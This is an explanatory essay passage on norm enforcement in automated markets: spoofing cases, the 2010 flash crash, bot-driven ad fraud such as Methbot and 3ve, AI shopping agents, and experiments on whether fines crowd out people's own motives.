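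A recent case, summarised in A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025), shows how hard it is to prove that orders were fake. In September 2023 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, sued the energy trading firm Logista and its chief executive over hundreds of trades between January and April 2020. The CFTC alleged that the fake orders made up, on average, more than 80% of the contracts on offer or wanted at their price. The defendants replied that their orders were typical of fast-moving energy markets and looked the same as everyone else's. In December 2025, more than five years after the trades, the CFTC agreed to drop the case permanently, leaving it unresolved whether the orders were honest.

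Pit traders never tried to stop spoofing, so their record can't show whether they would have policed it better than the courts. They were good at punishing reneging, but in those cases the other party to the deal had witnessed the breach and nobody needed to guess what the offender had meant. With spoofing, they could have acted on a pattern of small signs without meeting a legal standard of proof, though they would then have punished some honest traders, who would have lost business rather than liberty. They also wouldn't have had to define the offence beforehand, which MacKenzie doubts anyone could do fully, because it means specifying where clever strategy ends and bad faith begins.

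Trading firms have tried to recognise suspicious behaviour in the order book. One of MacKenzie's interviewees had programmed his firm's algorithms to give a single large order less weight than several small ones with the same total size. Another firm noticed somebody repeatedly increasing the size of an order at the best price, which sent it to the back of the queue each time. An honest trader would want to be at the front, but a spoofer would prefer the back because the order still affects everyone's estimates there and is less likely to trade. Firms that detect spoofing can protect themselves and make it less profitable, but they can't exclude a trader whose name they don't know.

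Punishment therefore depends mainly on the authorities, and it is slower than in the pit, where traders could have excluded somebody for reneging the same morning. In May 2026 the CFTC settled with Sidney Lebental, former head of a trading desk at a large financial institution, over about 50 alleged spoofs. Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026) dates them to between January and September 2019, more than six and a half years before the settlement. Lebental agreed to pay $200,000 and stay out of the market for a month, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026).

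Criminal cases continue as well. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced a guilty plea by Mingran Wang, a fund manager accused of more than 3,000 instances of spoofing. Wang agreed to forfeit more than $1.3 million, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Parallel DOJ and SEC Spoofing Actions Against Fund Founder and Investment Manager* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, alleges that the scheme ran from October 2021 until at least November 2024 (SEC (2026)). It involved more than 150 thinly traded securities, whose prices a single trader can move more easily.

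Some penalties are large enough to deter a firm that expects to face them. According to Mark's *Spoofing and Layering*, the trading firm Tower Research Capital agreed in 2019 to pay $67.4 million, then a record for spoofing. The total included $10.5 million in surrendered gains. If that was everything Tower had earned from spoofing, a firm that cared only about money would have found spoofing unprofitable if the chance of paying such a penalty exceeded about 16%. The real chance is unknown because nobody knows how many spoofs go undetected. Mark also points out that no commonly accepted way exists to measure the losses that spoofing causes.

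Five commissioners left the CFTC in 2025, and by February 2026 it had one instead of the usual five, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement*. It also merged nine specialised enforcement task forces into two. These changes may not reduce the number of spoofing cases, since the CFTC said it would concentrate on fraud, manipulation and harm to retail customers. According to the Futures and Derivatives Law Report (2025), spoofing was likely to be among the agency's priorities.

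### The floor that stayed open

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in five minutes before recovering. Shares in the consultancy Accenture dropped from about $40.50 to one cent, and shares in the auction house Sotheby's jumped from $34 to $99,999.99.

A mutual fund's program seems to have triggered the 2010 flash crash while selling 75,000 index futures, worth nearly $4 billion. The program sold faster when trading was heavy, on the assumption that a busy market could absorb more. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs make huge numbers of very quick trades, bought some of the futures and then began reselling them. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. Many of the firms' programs then stopped trading because they had reached their risk limits or their supervisors had switched them off. In some shares, this left only placeholder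 orders at absurd prices, and the exchanges' matching engines completed trades at those prices because they had no rule to block them.

Prosecutors later accused Sarao of placing a fifth or more of all the sell orders for these futures during part of that day. But Sarao cancelled the main orders about a minute before the worst of the fall, which should have eased the pressure on prices. MacKenzie notes that the fall must have had other causes.

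Exchanges without trading floors later cancelled more than 15,000 trades as clearly erroneous, while the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) cancelled none from its floor. Beunza and Millo, who studied the NYSE's automation between 2003 and 2012, attribute the difference to the people it had kept on the floor.

The NYSE had difficulty keeping a role for its specialists, the dealers who organised trading in particular shares and bought or sold on their own account when needed. It first had specialists and software work side by side all day, but the specialists couldn't keep up. The exchange's market share fell from 83% in 2003 to 27% in 2009. A second design, introduced in November 2008, left ordinary trading to algorithms and brought people in at the start and end of the day and in crises. The specialists became "designated market makers", who mostly traded through algorithms but still had some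 duty to offer prices.

During the crash, brokers ran to the market makers' posts to confer. They saw no economic news to justify such falls and concluded that the prices on other exchanges weren't real. At one point Procter & Gamble traded at $56 at the NYSE and $39 elsewhere. Beunza and Millo also credit norm enforcement, because the market makers had to keep trading while high-frequency firms were free to leave.

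The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the NYSE also had different rules. Sharp price movements triggered automatic "Liquidity Replenishment Points", which switched trading in a share from the matching engine to a manual auction. This normally happened about 50 times a day. On 6 May it happened more than 70,000 times, an average of three times a second over the trading day, so people can hardly have considered each case carefully. The interruptions themselves may have prevented many bad trades by giving buyers time to return.

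The market makers' duty to trade was also a formal rule, and an exchange could impose a similar duty on firms that trade entirely by computer. We can learn little from that duty about whether informal disapproval among neighbours would have kept anyone in the market.

Beunza and Millo rule out some other explanations. The NYSE kept trading, and its market share rose from 21% on previous days to 26% during the half-hour around the crash. Its separate electronic exchange, NYSE Arca, did have to cancel trades, so the owner and brand don't explain the difference. But Arca lacked both a floor and the switch to manual auctions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the people from that of the interruption. To do that, researchers would need an exchange with the same interruptions and duties but no floor.

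Exchanges cancelled only trades at prices far from those before the crash, so the absence of cancelled trades does not mean that every price was sensible. The events of that afternoon are good evidence for slowing a market down when prices swing wildly, and suggestive evidence for having people there when it slows.

### What the traders' norms protected

The close ties that let traders punish anyone who broke a deal also helped them exploit outsiders. In Chicago, brokers could trade both for customers and for themselves, and many people suspected that groups of brokers steered the most profitable customer orders to one another. An undercover FBI investigation in the pits led to the indictment of 45 traders and a clerk in August 1989. When Leo Melamed, a former chair of the Mercantile Exchange, campaigned in the 1990s to limit trading within broker groups, he received death threats, and the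 exchange gave him a bodyguard.

In these cases, people enforced norms that were bad for customers. Warren (2018), in *The Persistence of Organizational Deviance*, observed something similar in six trading crowds on two financial exchanges. Traders ostracised colleagues to uphold norms that conflicted with the exchanges' rules, so a trader could be punished for obeying the exchange. Both exchanges prohibited such informal sanctions but had trouble detecting social rejection. Ostracised traders suffered personally and traded less successfully, and their firms then penalised them too. In the terms of the earlier theory, these crowds had plenty of third-party punishment but were using the wrong classification institution.

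Mitchel Abolafia, a sociologist who studied Wall Street's trading floors, found that specialists in New York had also abused their position, helping to manipulate the shares they were supposed to look after in the 1920s. In later decades the exchange controlled them through formal obligations and awarded new company listings to those who complied. Abolafia describes a culture in which traders constantly cited the rulebook. Even among people who worked side by side, good conduct depended partly on the exchange's power to withhold new listings.

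Automation probably made trading cheaper for ordinary investors. Beunza and Millo cite a 2011 study by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, which found that automation narrowed the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell a share. That gap is a cost to anyone who trades, so narrowing it helps investors every day, whereas flash crashes are rare. But the size of the gap doesn't measure the damage from those crashes or how traders treat each other.

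### Where the norms went

Some of the pits' customs disappeared. A broker can't call in a favour in an anonymous order book, and nobody can refuse to deal with a program because it sold into a falling market, as programs did in the flash crash. On the NYSE floor, part of the old expectation survived as the market makers' formal duty, but elsewhere firms could leave the market whenever they liked. Honest bidding, which pit traders never demanded, became a legal requirement. Violations carry prison sentences, but the authorities enforce the requirement slowly and with difficulty.

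Exchanges built other norms into their software. In the pits, the first trader to bid at a given price had an informal claim to the first deal, although favours and sharing could override it. Most matching engines now apply this priority exactly. Traders have responded by competing to reach the front of the queue. They pay to put their computers next to the exchange's, and they use special order types that are available only to some. Many regard these orders as queue-jumping, but they can't penalise the firms that use them, so they have to persuade the exchange or a regulator to change the rules.

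Software can also bring back the conduct that the old norm existed to prevent. In foreign exchange, large banks had enough influence over some trading venues to obtain a privilege called "last look". MacKenzie explains that after the matching engine finds a match, the bank's algorithm has up to a second to accept or reject the trade. A pit trader who backed out of an accepted deal could have lost the right to trade in the pit.

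## Why has fraud by bots persisted in automated advertising markets?

Companies that advertise online often don't know what they have bought, whereas futures traders do, even when they are deceived about the price. Advertisers pay for people to see their ads, but the visitor to a page may be a bot, a program that acts automatically, and the advertiser usually can't tell. Fraud by bots has continued for more than a decade despite prison sentences, public lists of authorised sellers and an industry of firms paid to detect it.

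### How software sells an ad

In programmatic advertising, software buys and sells ad space one view at a time. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) describes the steps. When a reader opens an article, a supply-side platform, which sells space for publishers, offers the empty slot to an exchange. The exchange requests bids from demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers and base their bids on data about the page and the visitor. The winner's ad then appears. All this happens in a fraction of a second, while the page loads.

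The advertiser's money passes through these companies in the opposite direction. Each takes a share, and the publisher gets what is left. Intermediaries often resell a slot through further auctions, which adds companies to the chain.

No person looks at each transaction, and doing so would hardly be worthwhile. One security firm has assumed a price of $13 per thousand views for video ads, or 1.3 cents per view.

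A fraudster can lie about the visitor, the website or both. The exchange judges whether a visitor is human largely from signals sent by the visitor's computer, such as its browser type and internet address, and a bot can fake these. The request for bids also names the website, so the owner of a worthless site can give a famous newspaper's address instead, a practice called domain spoofing. Someone who tells both lies can sell ad space without having any readers or a real website.

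### Who would complain?

Intermediaries earn money from fake views as well as real ones. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2024) explains that ad networks take a fraction of each winning bid, so they want as many sellers and sales as possible. If intermediaries keep 30% of a $100,000 campaign and bots account for a tenth of the views, the intermediaries earn $3,000 from bots and would lose that money by blocking them.

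The advertiser has lost $10,000 but may never find out. If the campaign produces a tenth fewer sales than expected, the cause could just as easily be a dull ad or a slow month.

The advertiser's staff may not want to look closely for fraud either. Jay Friedman, chief executive of the ad agency Goodway Group, told AdExchanger's *Adalytics* that advertisers pay verification firms to absolve them of risk. Agencies can blame those firms when something goes wrong, and the departments that control spending rarely hold marketing staff responsible for wasted views.

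Some publishers refuse to show ads to bots. The Arena Group, which runs several magazine sites, says bots typically make up 25–30% of its visits, and that advertisers would stop working with it if they couldn't trust it. But a publisher can only police its own pages, and can't see the auctions where others sell ad space on fake ones.

The industry avoids having to establish intent, which proved difficult in spoofing cases, by using a broad category called invalid traffic. The Media Rating Council, which accredits companies that measure audiences, defines this in its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) as activity that doesn't represent legitimate traffic and so shouldn't count towards an audience. Visits from a search engine's crawler are invalid traffic even though they aren't fraudulent. Routine checks, such as comparing visitors with a list of known bots,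 can catch "general" invalid traffic. "Sophisticated" invalid traffic, which includes bots posing as people, takes more analysis to find.

### Methbot and 3ve

The Methbot scheme ran from September 2014 to December 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, Aleksandr Zhukov operated a supposed advertising network called Media Methane, which other networks paid to place ads on websites. Zhukov instead rented more than 2,000 servers in data centres and programmed them to load the ads on blank pages. The servers falsely labelled these pages as belonging to more than 6,000 publishers, including The New York Times.

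The bots faked mouse movements, stopped videos halfway through and appeared to be signed in to Facebook. Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them in the names of major internet providers to make the servers look like home computers.

Victims paid more than $7 million for ads that nobody saw. A jury convicted Zhukov in May 2021, and that November a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $3.8 million. Zhukov had personally made more than $4.8 million, so the forfeiture alone would have left the scheme profitable. The prison sentence was a much heavier penalty, but it came seven years after the fraud began.

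The second scheme, 3ve, used other people's computers. Prosecutors alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* that Sergey Ovsyannikov and two others ran it from December 2015 to October 2018, also behind a supposed ad network. They used a botnet, a network of computers infected with malicious software, to load ads onto fabricated pages. The ads loaded in hidden browsers on more than 1.7 million machines without their owners noticing. These machines had genuine home or office internet addresses, so the operators had less to fake. They also checked whether security companies had flagged a machine.

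Businesses paid more than $29 million for 3ve's fake views. In late 2018, police in Malaysia, Bulgaria and Estonia arrested Ovsyannikov, Zhukov and one other defendant, while five more remained at large. The FBI seized 31 internet domains and searched 89 servers to shut down the botnets.

Prosecutors also accused Ovsyannikov of helping with Methbot. The security firm White Ops exposed that scheme in December 2016, yet 3ve continued for almost two more years. Publicity without arrests evidently didn't deter 3ve's operators.

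### How much money is lost?

White Ops, now called Human Security, gave a far larger figure for Methbot than the courts later did. *Russian cybergang scored millions in fake-ad scam* (Arbel, 2016) reported the company's estimate that the scheme had been taking $3 million to $5 million a day since about early October 2016. That comes to $240 million to $400 million over the roughly 80 days to the report's publication. Prosecutors attributed $7 million to the scheme over more than two years.

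According to Krebs on Security, White Ops reached its figure by estimating how many fake views Methbot could serve each day and multiplying that number by an assumed price of $13 per thousand views. The result is what Methbot could have earned if it had run at full capacity and sold every view at that price. The Justice Department instead counted what victims paid.

The official figures suggest that White Ops's estimate assumed too high a price per view. Prosecutors said that Methbot faked billions of views and received $7 million. If it faked two billion, it earned $3.50 per thousand, and less if it faked more. Prosecutors may have missed some payments, so the true loss could be well above $7 million. But White Ops sold anti-fraud software, so it stood to gain from a high estimate.

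Estimates for the whole industry are no more consistent. One vendor estimated invalid ad traffic at $63 billion worldwide for 2025 (Piracy Monitor, *Invalid ad traffic for 2025 estimated at $63B globally*), while another, DoubleVerify (2025), put ad fraud at $70 billion in the United States alone. Yet DoubleVerify's own measurements in North America found that only 0.5% to 0.9% of traffic on computers and phones was fraudulent or sophisticated invalid traffic (PPC Land, *DoubleVerify*). If 0.9% of all spending were fraudulent, losses of $70 billion would require a market of nearly $8 trillion. The ads that DoubleVerify checks are presumably cleaner than the rest, but the rest would need an extremely high fraud rate to explain the difference.

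Trends are also hard to interpret. The fraud rate DoubleVerify reports for North American desktop computers fell by 48% in a year. But the OECD's *AI-Driven CTV Ad Fraud Surges 140% Globally, Causing Financial Harm to Advertisers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, relays the company's finding that fraud schemes in internet-connected television rose by 140%. Both could be true, because the number of schemes doesn't measure how much money they took. Without a dependable total, advertisers can't tell whether the remedies they pay for are reducing fraud.

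### Public lists of sellers

In 2017, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, introduced ads.txt to combat domain spoofing. It is a public file on a publisher's website that lists the companies allowed to sell its space and the publisher's account number with each. A companion file, sellers.json, lists the accounts that an exchange pays and who owns them. A buyer who is offered space on The New York Times can check whether the newspaper has authorised the seller. Media Methane would have failed this check, but Methbot ended before ads.txt existed.

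Neither file shows whether the visitor is human. *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) points out that ads.txt works only if everyone respects it. Selling platforms have to turn away unauthorised ad space, and buying platforms have to refuse any that gets through, so both give up sales to protect someone else's money.

Fraudsters can also pass the checks by sharing an account. Suppose a respectable sports site lets a fake news site use its account number in return for part of the revenue. The number is genuine and the exchange has approved its owner, so the sale looks legitimate. Buyers can't reject every site whose name differs from the account holder's, because publishers often use one account for several sites they own. The industry calls account sharing between unrelated sites "dark pooling".

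Vekaria and colleagues found nearly 80,000 cases of pooling, some of them innocent. They confirmed that misinformation sites used 297 pools across 38 exchanges, and they found ads from 55 reputable brands on such sites. The brands they contacted generally hadn't known their ads were there, although several were paying for a service meant to keep their ads away from objectionable pages.

For their 2024 study, the same researchers notified about 2,900 publishers, ad networks and advertisers, over nine months, of dark pools that involved them. Of the ad networks they contacted, 81.6% fixed pools in their own network. Notifying publishers was least effective. Messages from an activist group generally worked about as well as messages from academics.

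Dark pools had survived partly because nobody was reporting them. Most ad networks acted when an outsider showed them a specific problem, even though they profit from the extra sales, which is encouraging for enforcement. They may have been embarrassed or afraid of exposure, and some replies to Vekaria and colleagues also expressed concern.

### Paying someone to look for bots

Many advertisers pay specialist firms to keep their ads away from bots. In March 2025, Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* tested these services against records from three harmless bots that had visited more than two million websites over seven years. One of them, HTTP Archive, studies how web pages are built, openly identifies itself as a bot, and had been on the industry's standard list of bots since 2013.

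These bots were shown ads from thousands of brands. Some US Navy ads went to declared bots in Google's data centres even though the ads' code referred to DoubleVerify's bot-avoidance service. A tool from Integral Ad Science (IAS), another detection firm, labelled declared bots as human on 17% of visits and undeclared ones on 77%. In one case from February 2023, the IAS tool correctly identified a bot, but other companies in the chain still showed it an ad for a Nashville music venue.

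Google told AdExchanger that it doesn't necessarily charge for an ad shown to a bot. It sometimes serves the ad deliberately so that fraudsters don't learn they've been detected. DoubleVerify likewise said that it removes such views from the billable count afterwards. The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) largely supports them. Its standards require companies to filter invalid views after an ad has run and advise caution about blocking them beforehand, because blocking reveals how the detection works.

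These replies show why advertisers don't necessarily lose money when an ad is served to a bot, and Adalytics warned readers not to infer the scale of the problem or who was at fault. But the replies don't establish that advertisers get their money back. Adalytics says some clients' invoices suggested they had paid for views by declared bots, while the Media Rating Council doesn't see billing. After DoubleVerify removes a bot's view from its count, the advertiser still has to settle the difference with the platform that bought the ad. DoubleVerify quotes a Wall Street Journal report that buyers rarely seek refunds because detection firms report so few bots. If detectors miss many bots, their low counts discourage checks that might reveal the mistake.

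To grant accreditation, the Council's auditors test whether a detection firm's lists and software work, but the buying and selling platforms decide whether to use them. The Council had accredited neither the IAS publisher tool that Adalytics examined nor the firm's system for detecting bots before a bid.

Adalytics sells a competing service, so its findings should be treated with caution. DoubleVerify sued it, alleging that the report falsely implied that customers regularly paid for views by bots. In April 2026, a federal court in Maryland allowed most of the claims to proceed, according to *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026). DoubleVerify says that its advance filter removes 99% of general invalid traffic and that it later caught every view in the report that it could trace. The court has not yet decided whether the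 report was misleading. If it was, the lawsuit penalizes a false report, but the risk of being sued also makes it more expensive to report a real breach.

Sharma (2026), in *We're introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads*, announced on 12 November that Google would show advertisers how much its filtering of invalid traffic had saved them and how much Google had credited back to them. Advertisers could not see both amounts before. The figures cover only the invalid traffic Google detects, so advertisers still can't use them to judge how much it misses.

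### When the bot is shopping for someone

The old rule was that advertisers shouldn't pay for bot traffic, because they wanted to reach people. That rule makes much less sense when AI agents browse and shop for their users. These agents still produce little traffic, but *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that traffic from AI systems of all kinds nearly tripled in 2025, and that more than 95% of it involved retail, media or travel.

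*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) found that agents will use an ad if it helps with their task. They preferred clearly marked facts, such as a price or a location, to pictures and emotional appeals. If an agent looking for a hotel reads an ad and books a room, the hotel gains a paying guest from a view that the old rule would treat as worthless. A perfume company that paid to show the same agent a glamorous photograph probably gains nothing.

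Clicks are also ambiguous, because an honest customer's agent can click on an ad and cost the advertiser money even when the customer has no interest in the product. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025) cites an experiment in which agents without good ways of recognising ads clicked on 86% of deceptive pop-ups. DoubleVerify's researchers attributed 15% of clicks in campaigns without bot protection to AI bots, but noted that not all such bots are fraudulent.

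In *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human*, DoubleVerify's chief executive, Zagorski, argues that the industry needs new language to distinguish trusted agents from fraudulent or wasteful bots. His company presumably wants to sell a service that does this, but the problem is real. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (July 2026) lists the treatment of ads seen by agents working for people as a grey area. The Council expects to finish its new AI standards in phases by early 2027.

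Detection firms will find the new distinction harder to apply. *FP-Agent* (2026) explains that an agent may run in a remote data centre or inside a person's own browser. An agent in a data centre can look like one of Methbot's servers, while one in a browser shares its user's internet address, as 3ve's hidden browsers did. Websites that block every suspected bot will turn away customers, but fraudsters will pose as shopping agents if websites admit anything that claims to be one.

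Several schemes for identifying agents aim to show who sent them, which would help. But an identified agent could still be loading ads to earn money for a website's owner. To decide whether a view deserves payment, somebody also has to know what the agent was trying to do, a question of intent that the old definition avoided.

### Would AI agents be easier to police?

Advertising lacks much of what made the trading pit's boycott work. Unlike a cheated pit trader, an advertiser rarely knows it has bought a fake view, and the companies best placed to notice earn money from each sale. In the earlier model's terms, both the chance of exposure and the share of counterparties who act on it are low. None of the loss estimates compares automated advertising with ads sold by people, so they can't show how much of the fraud was caused by automation.

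Many purchases by AI agents would be easier to check. If an agent orders 500 boxes and only 400 arrive, somebody in the warehouse will probably notice. The buyer knows what it was owed and can complain, and it has a reason to because it needed the missing boxes. Ad fraud is a closer parallel for purchases whose results nobody inspects, such as data that one program buys for another.

Cheating would be easier to penalise if each agent had a known principal. A shopping agent normally acts for a customer with a name and a bank account, unlike Methbot's bots, which pretended to be thousands of unconnected people. Yet Media Methane also had a name, bank accounts and contracts with other networks, and it operated for more than two years. Its partners could have stopped dealing with it at any time, but they either didn't know about the fraud or had too little reason to look for it.

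Companies that run shopping agents may have a similar conflict of interest. A company that charges sellers for each completed sale, as Meta plans to, would lose income when its agent refused to buy from a disreputable seller, much as an ad network loses income when it blocks a bot.

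## Do automated penalties weaken people's own willingness to uphold norms?

Software could do some of the enforcing that people stop doing. An online marketplace could fine a seller as soon as a parcel is late, without waiting for the buyer to complain or for other buyers to organise a boycott. Sellers would then be more likely to be penalised for a breach, and sooner. But many people keep their word even when nobody would catch them, and automatic fines might weaken that motive. If so, people would break norms more often where software can't detect it.

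### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind with any child whose parents hadn't arrived. The parents' contract did not specify what would happen if they came late.

At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. The other four served as a control group. At the start of the 17th week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

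| Period | Late pick-ups per week, centres with the fine | Late pick-ups per week, control centres |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

These figures are averages per centre. Late pick-ups rose in all six centres that introduced the fine and stayed high after it ended. Parents knew that staff would record every late arrival, so lateness was certain to cost them more, and the deterrence models discussed earlier would predict fewer late pick-ups. Most parents still came on time. With about 34 children per centre and five days a week, 18.5 late pick-ups a week are roughly 11% of the total, up from 5%.

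Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data can't rule out either. One is that parents had seen the teacher who waited with their child as doing them a kindness, which they shouldn't exploit. Once the centre charged for lateness, they could regard the extra time as a service and buy as much as they liked. It was cheap compared with a babysitter, who earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

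The other explanation is that parents took the small fine to be the worst the centre would do. Before the centre announced it, they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might even have expelled their child. This explanation doesn't depend on parents feeling guilty.

Parents kept coming late after the fine ended. This is easier to explain if they had learned something about the centre, because removing the fine gave them no new reason to fear expulsion. If they were following a norm about kindness, free help should have become a kindness again, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain the lateness. But they observed only four weeks without the fine, so they can't show whether parents' earlier restraint eventually returned.

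A marketplace that fines late sellers can reserve a harsher penalty, such as a ban, for repeat offenders. This could help if fines encourage lateness by showing sellers how mild the consequences are. If fines instead lead sellers to treat lateness as something they can pay for, a harsher penalty may deter them without restoring their sense that lateness is wrong.

### How a penalty can weaken a motive

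Motivation crowding occurs when an outside reward or penalty changes, and usually weakens, people's own motive to behave well. Suppose a parent would gain 15 shekels' worth of convenience by coming late but would feel guilt equivalent to losing 20, and so comes on time. If a fine of 10 left the guilt unchanged, the fine and guilt together would total 30, and the parent would still come on time. If the fine instead cuts the guilt to 2, the total is only 12, which is less than the 15 gained, so the parent comes late. A fine of 30 would keep the parent punctual even with so little guilt, but because of the fine rather than the guilt.

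A penalty can still work when it crowds out some of people's own motivation. If the same fine of 10 cut the guilt only to 12, the total deterrent would be 22, slightly more than before, though the gain would be smaller than the fine. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed 50 experiments and found that such effects are common. Incentives sometimes strengthen people's own motives, which economists call crowding in, but this appears to happen less often. They also cite cases where incentives work much as standard theory predicts. Former convicts in Italy, for example, committed fewer crimes when they faced longer sentences for reoffending.

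Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe four ways incentives can change motives. A penalty can change the meaning of an act, as when a price makes people think of a situation as a market where ordinary moral rules don't apply. It can reveal what the person imposing it thinks of others, such as that they are lazy or dishonest. It can reduce people's sense that they are acting freely. And over longer periods, it can affect which values people learn.

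The presence of an incentive can matter as well as its size. Gneezy and Rustichini describe another experiment, in which they paid people to take an intelligence test. Those who were also offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those offered no extra money.

Loss of autonomy is easiest to see in young children, who are unlikely to infer much about the giver from a reward. In one experiment covered by the survey, children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object. After the experimenters rewarded them with a toy, they helped 40% less often.

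### Control and distrust

In a 2006 study, the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld let one player either require a second player to do at least a minimum amount for them or leave the choice open. The second players did less on average when the minimum was in force, which Falk and Kosfeld attributed to those players feeling mistrusted. A later experiment found the same effect among players who had made informal agreements, but the effect disappeared when the minimum applied to both sides.

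Fehr and Rockenbach tested penalties in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (2003). They paired anonymous strangers and gave each player 10 units of money. One player, the investor, could send some of theirs to the other, the trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. Each pair played only once, so a selfish trustee would return nothing.

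In 24 pairs, the investor had no way to penalise the trustee. In another 45, the investor could threaten a fine of 4 units if the trustee returned less than the investor asked for, and 30 investors did so. Trustees returned 40.6% of the tripled money when no fine was available, 30.3% when the investor threatened one, and 47.6% when the investor could have threatened one but chose not to. Investors who made the threat ended up with 9.2 units on average, compared with 13.8 for those who chose not to.

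Investors chose whether to threaten a fine, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Those who made no threat also sent more money, which itself encourages generosity. After Fehr and Rockenbach controlled for the amounts sent and requested, the threat still reduced returns by about 4.6 units.

Threats reduced returns mainly when they backed up greedy requests. When investors asked for enough to leave themselves better off than the trustee, trustees returned 22% under threat and 60% without it. When investors asked for less, the figures were 35% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People seem to object more to someone using a penalty to take an unfair share than to the penalty itself.

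Penalties may remain popular even when they do harm. Fehr and Rockenbach showed these results to 50 new investors before they played, and 34 of them threatened the fine anyway. Fehr and Rockenbach infer that many people want to punish cheats even at their own expense. Voters or customers might therefore support automatic fines whether or not the fines improve conduct.

### When penalties support a norm

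The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine also fined parents for late pick-ups, with the opposite result from Haifa. Its 32 after-school centres introduced the fine in January 2013, and late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, a drop of nearly 40% (Deschamps and Pénin, *La construction d'une sanction*, 2014).

Deschamps and Pénin attribute the success to how the town designed the penalty. It consulted parents and staff first, and its publicity emphasised the trouble lateness caused staff rather than the money it cost the town. The penalty rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort. Both explanations of the Haifa result can account for the success. The town presented lateness as a wrong done to somebody, and parents could infer from the threat of exclusion that the fine was not the worst that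 could happen.

The French evidence can't show which feature mattered. It compares one year with the next in a single town, so something else may have changed. Lateness was also rarer there to begin with, at around 0.6% of pick-ups compared with 5% in Haifa, so the parents may have been unusual.

Surveys that described the day-care situation to online respondents did not reproduce the Haifa result either. Respondents said that a fine would make them come late less often, and that they would return to their earlier habits if it ended. People may misjudge how they would behave at the end of a long working day, so these answers are weaker evidence than counts of real pick-ups. They still suggest that people don't automatically see a fine as a price.

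Group experiments give more support to penalties. The review *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* cites two meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) which found that punishments or rewards can increase cooperation. In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand ran an experiment that helps explain how. They put 516 Americans into groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, each player received 140 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.2 or 1.5 and divided equally. The group did best if everyone contributed everything, but each player earned more by contributing nothing.

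In some groups, players had a 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% chance of being inspected each round, depending on the group. Inspected players lost 1.5 points for every point they had held back. Players contributed about 46% of their points without inspections and 83% with them. A 5% chance of inspection worked about as well as a 20% chance.

A purely selfish player would have ignored these fines. Holding back one point gained at least 0.5 points, while the expected fine was only 0.075 points at the lowest inspection rate and 0.3 at the highest. So the inspections must have worked partly in some other way, perhaps by making players confident that others would contribute or by showing them what they were supposed to do. Players might also have overestimated their chances of getting caught.

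The better behaviour continued after the inspections ended. When players could then give part of a new sum to a stranger, those who had faced inspections gave 32%, while the others gave 25%. Stagnaro and colleagues argue that people learn habits in settings where cooperation pays and carry them into settings where it doesn't. They also cite a 2016 experiment in which observers could reward cooperators and penalise cheats during the first half of a game. Cooperation remained higher in the second half, when the observers could no longer intervene.

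Other experiments give mixed results on how far such habits spread. In a 2021 experiment by Engl and colleagues, as summarized by the American Economic Association, people played two games at the same time. A rule in one game that forced everyone to contribute at least 20 points also raised contributions in the other, which had no such rule. But players did not become more trusting in later games. In a similar test in Georgia, experiencing strong central enforcement did not make people cooperate more afterwards.

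The Haifa fine interrupted an existing custom halfway through the year, whereas Stagnaro and colleagues' participants played under the rules from the start and had no shared history for a fine to disturb. This difference may explain much of the conflict between the results. A new marketplace that announces its fines on the first day is closer to the laboratory game, while a trade association that adds fines to long-standing customs is closer to Haifa.

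The punisher's motives also affect how people respond to punishment. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that paying third parties to punish made the people they punished contribute less to others. A punisher who profits from each case may be objecting to the offence or may just want the money, so the offender learns less from the punishment about what the group considers wrong. The groups in their experiments didn't notice the problem and rewarded severe punishment, which left them worse off.

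### Leaving punishment to somebody else

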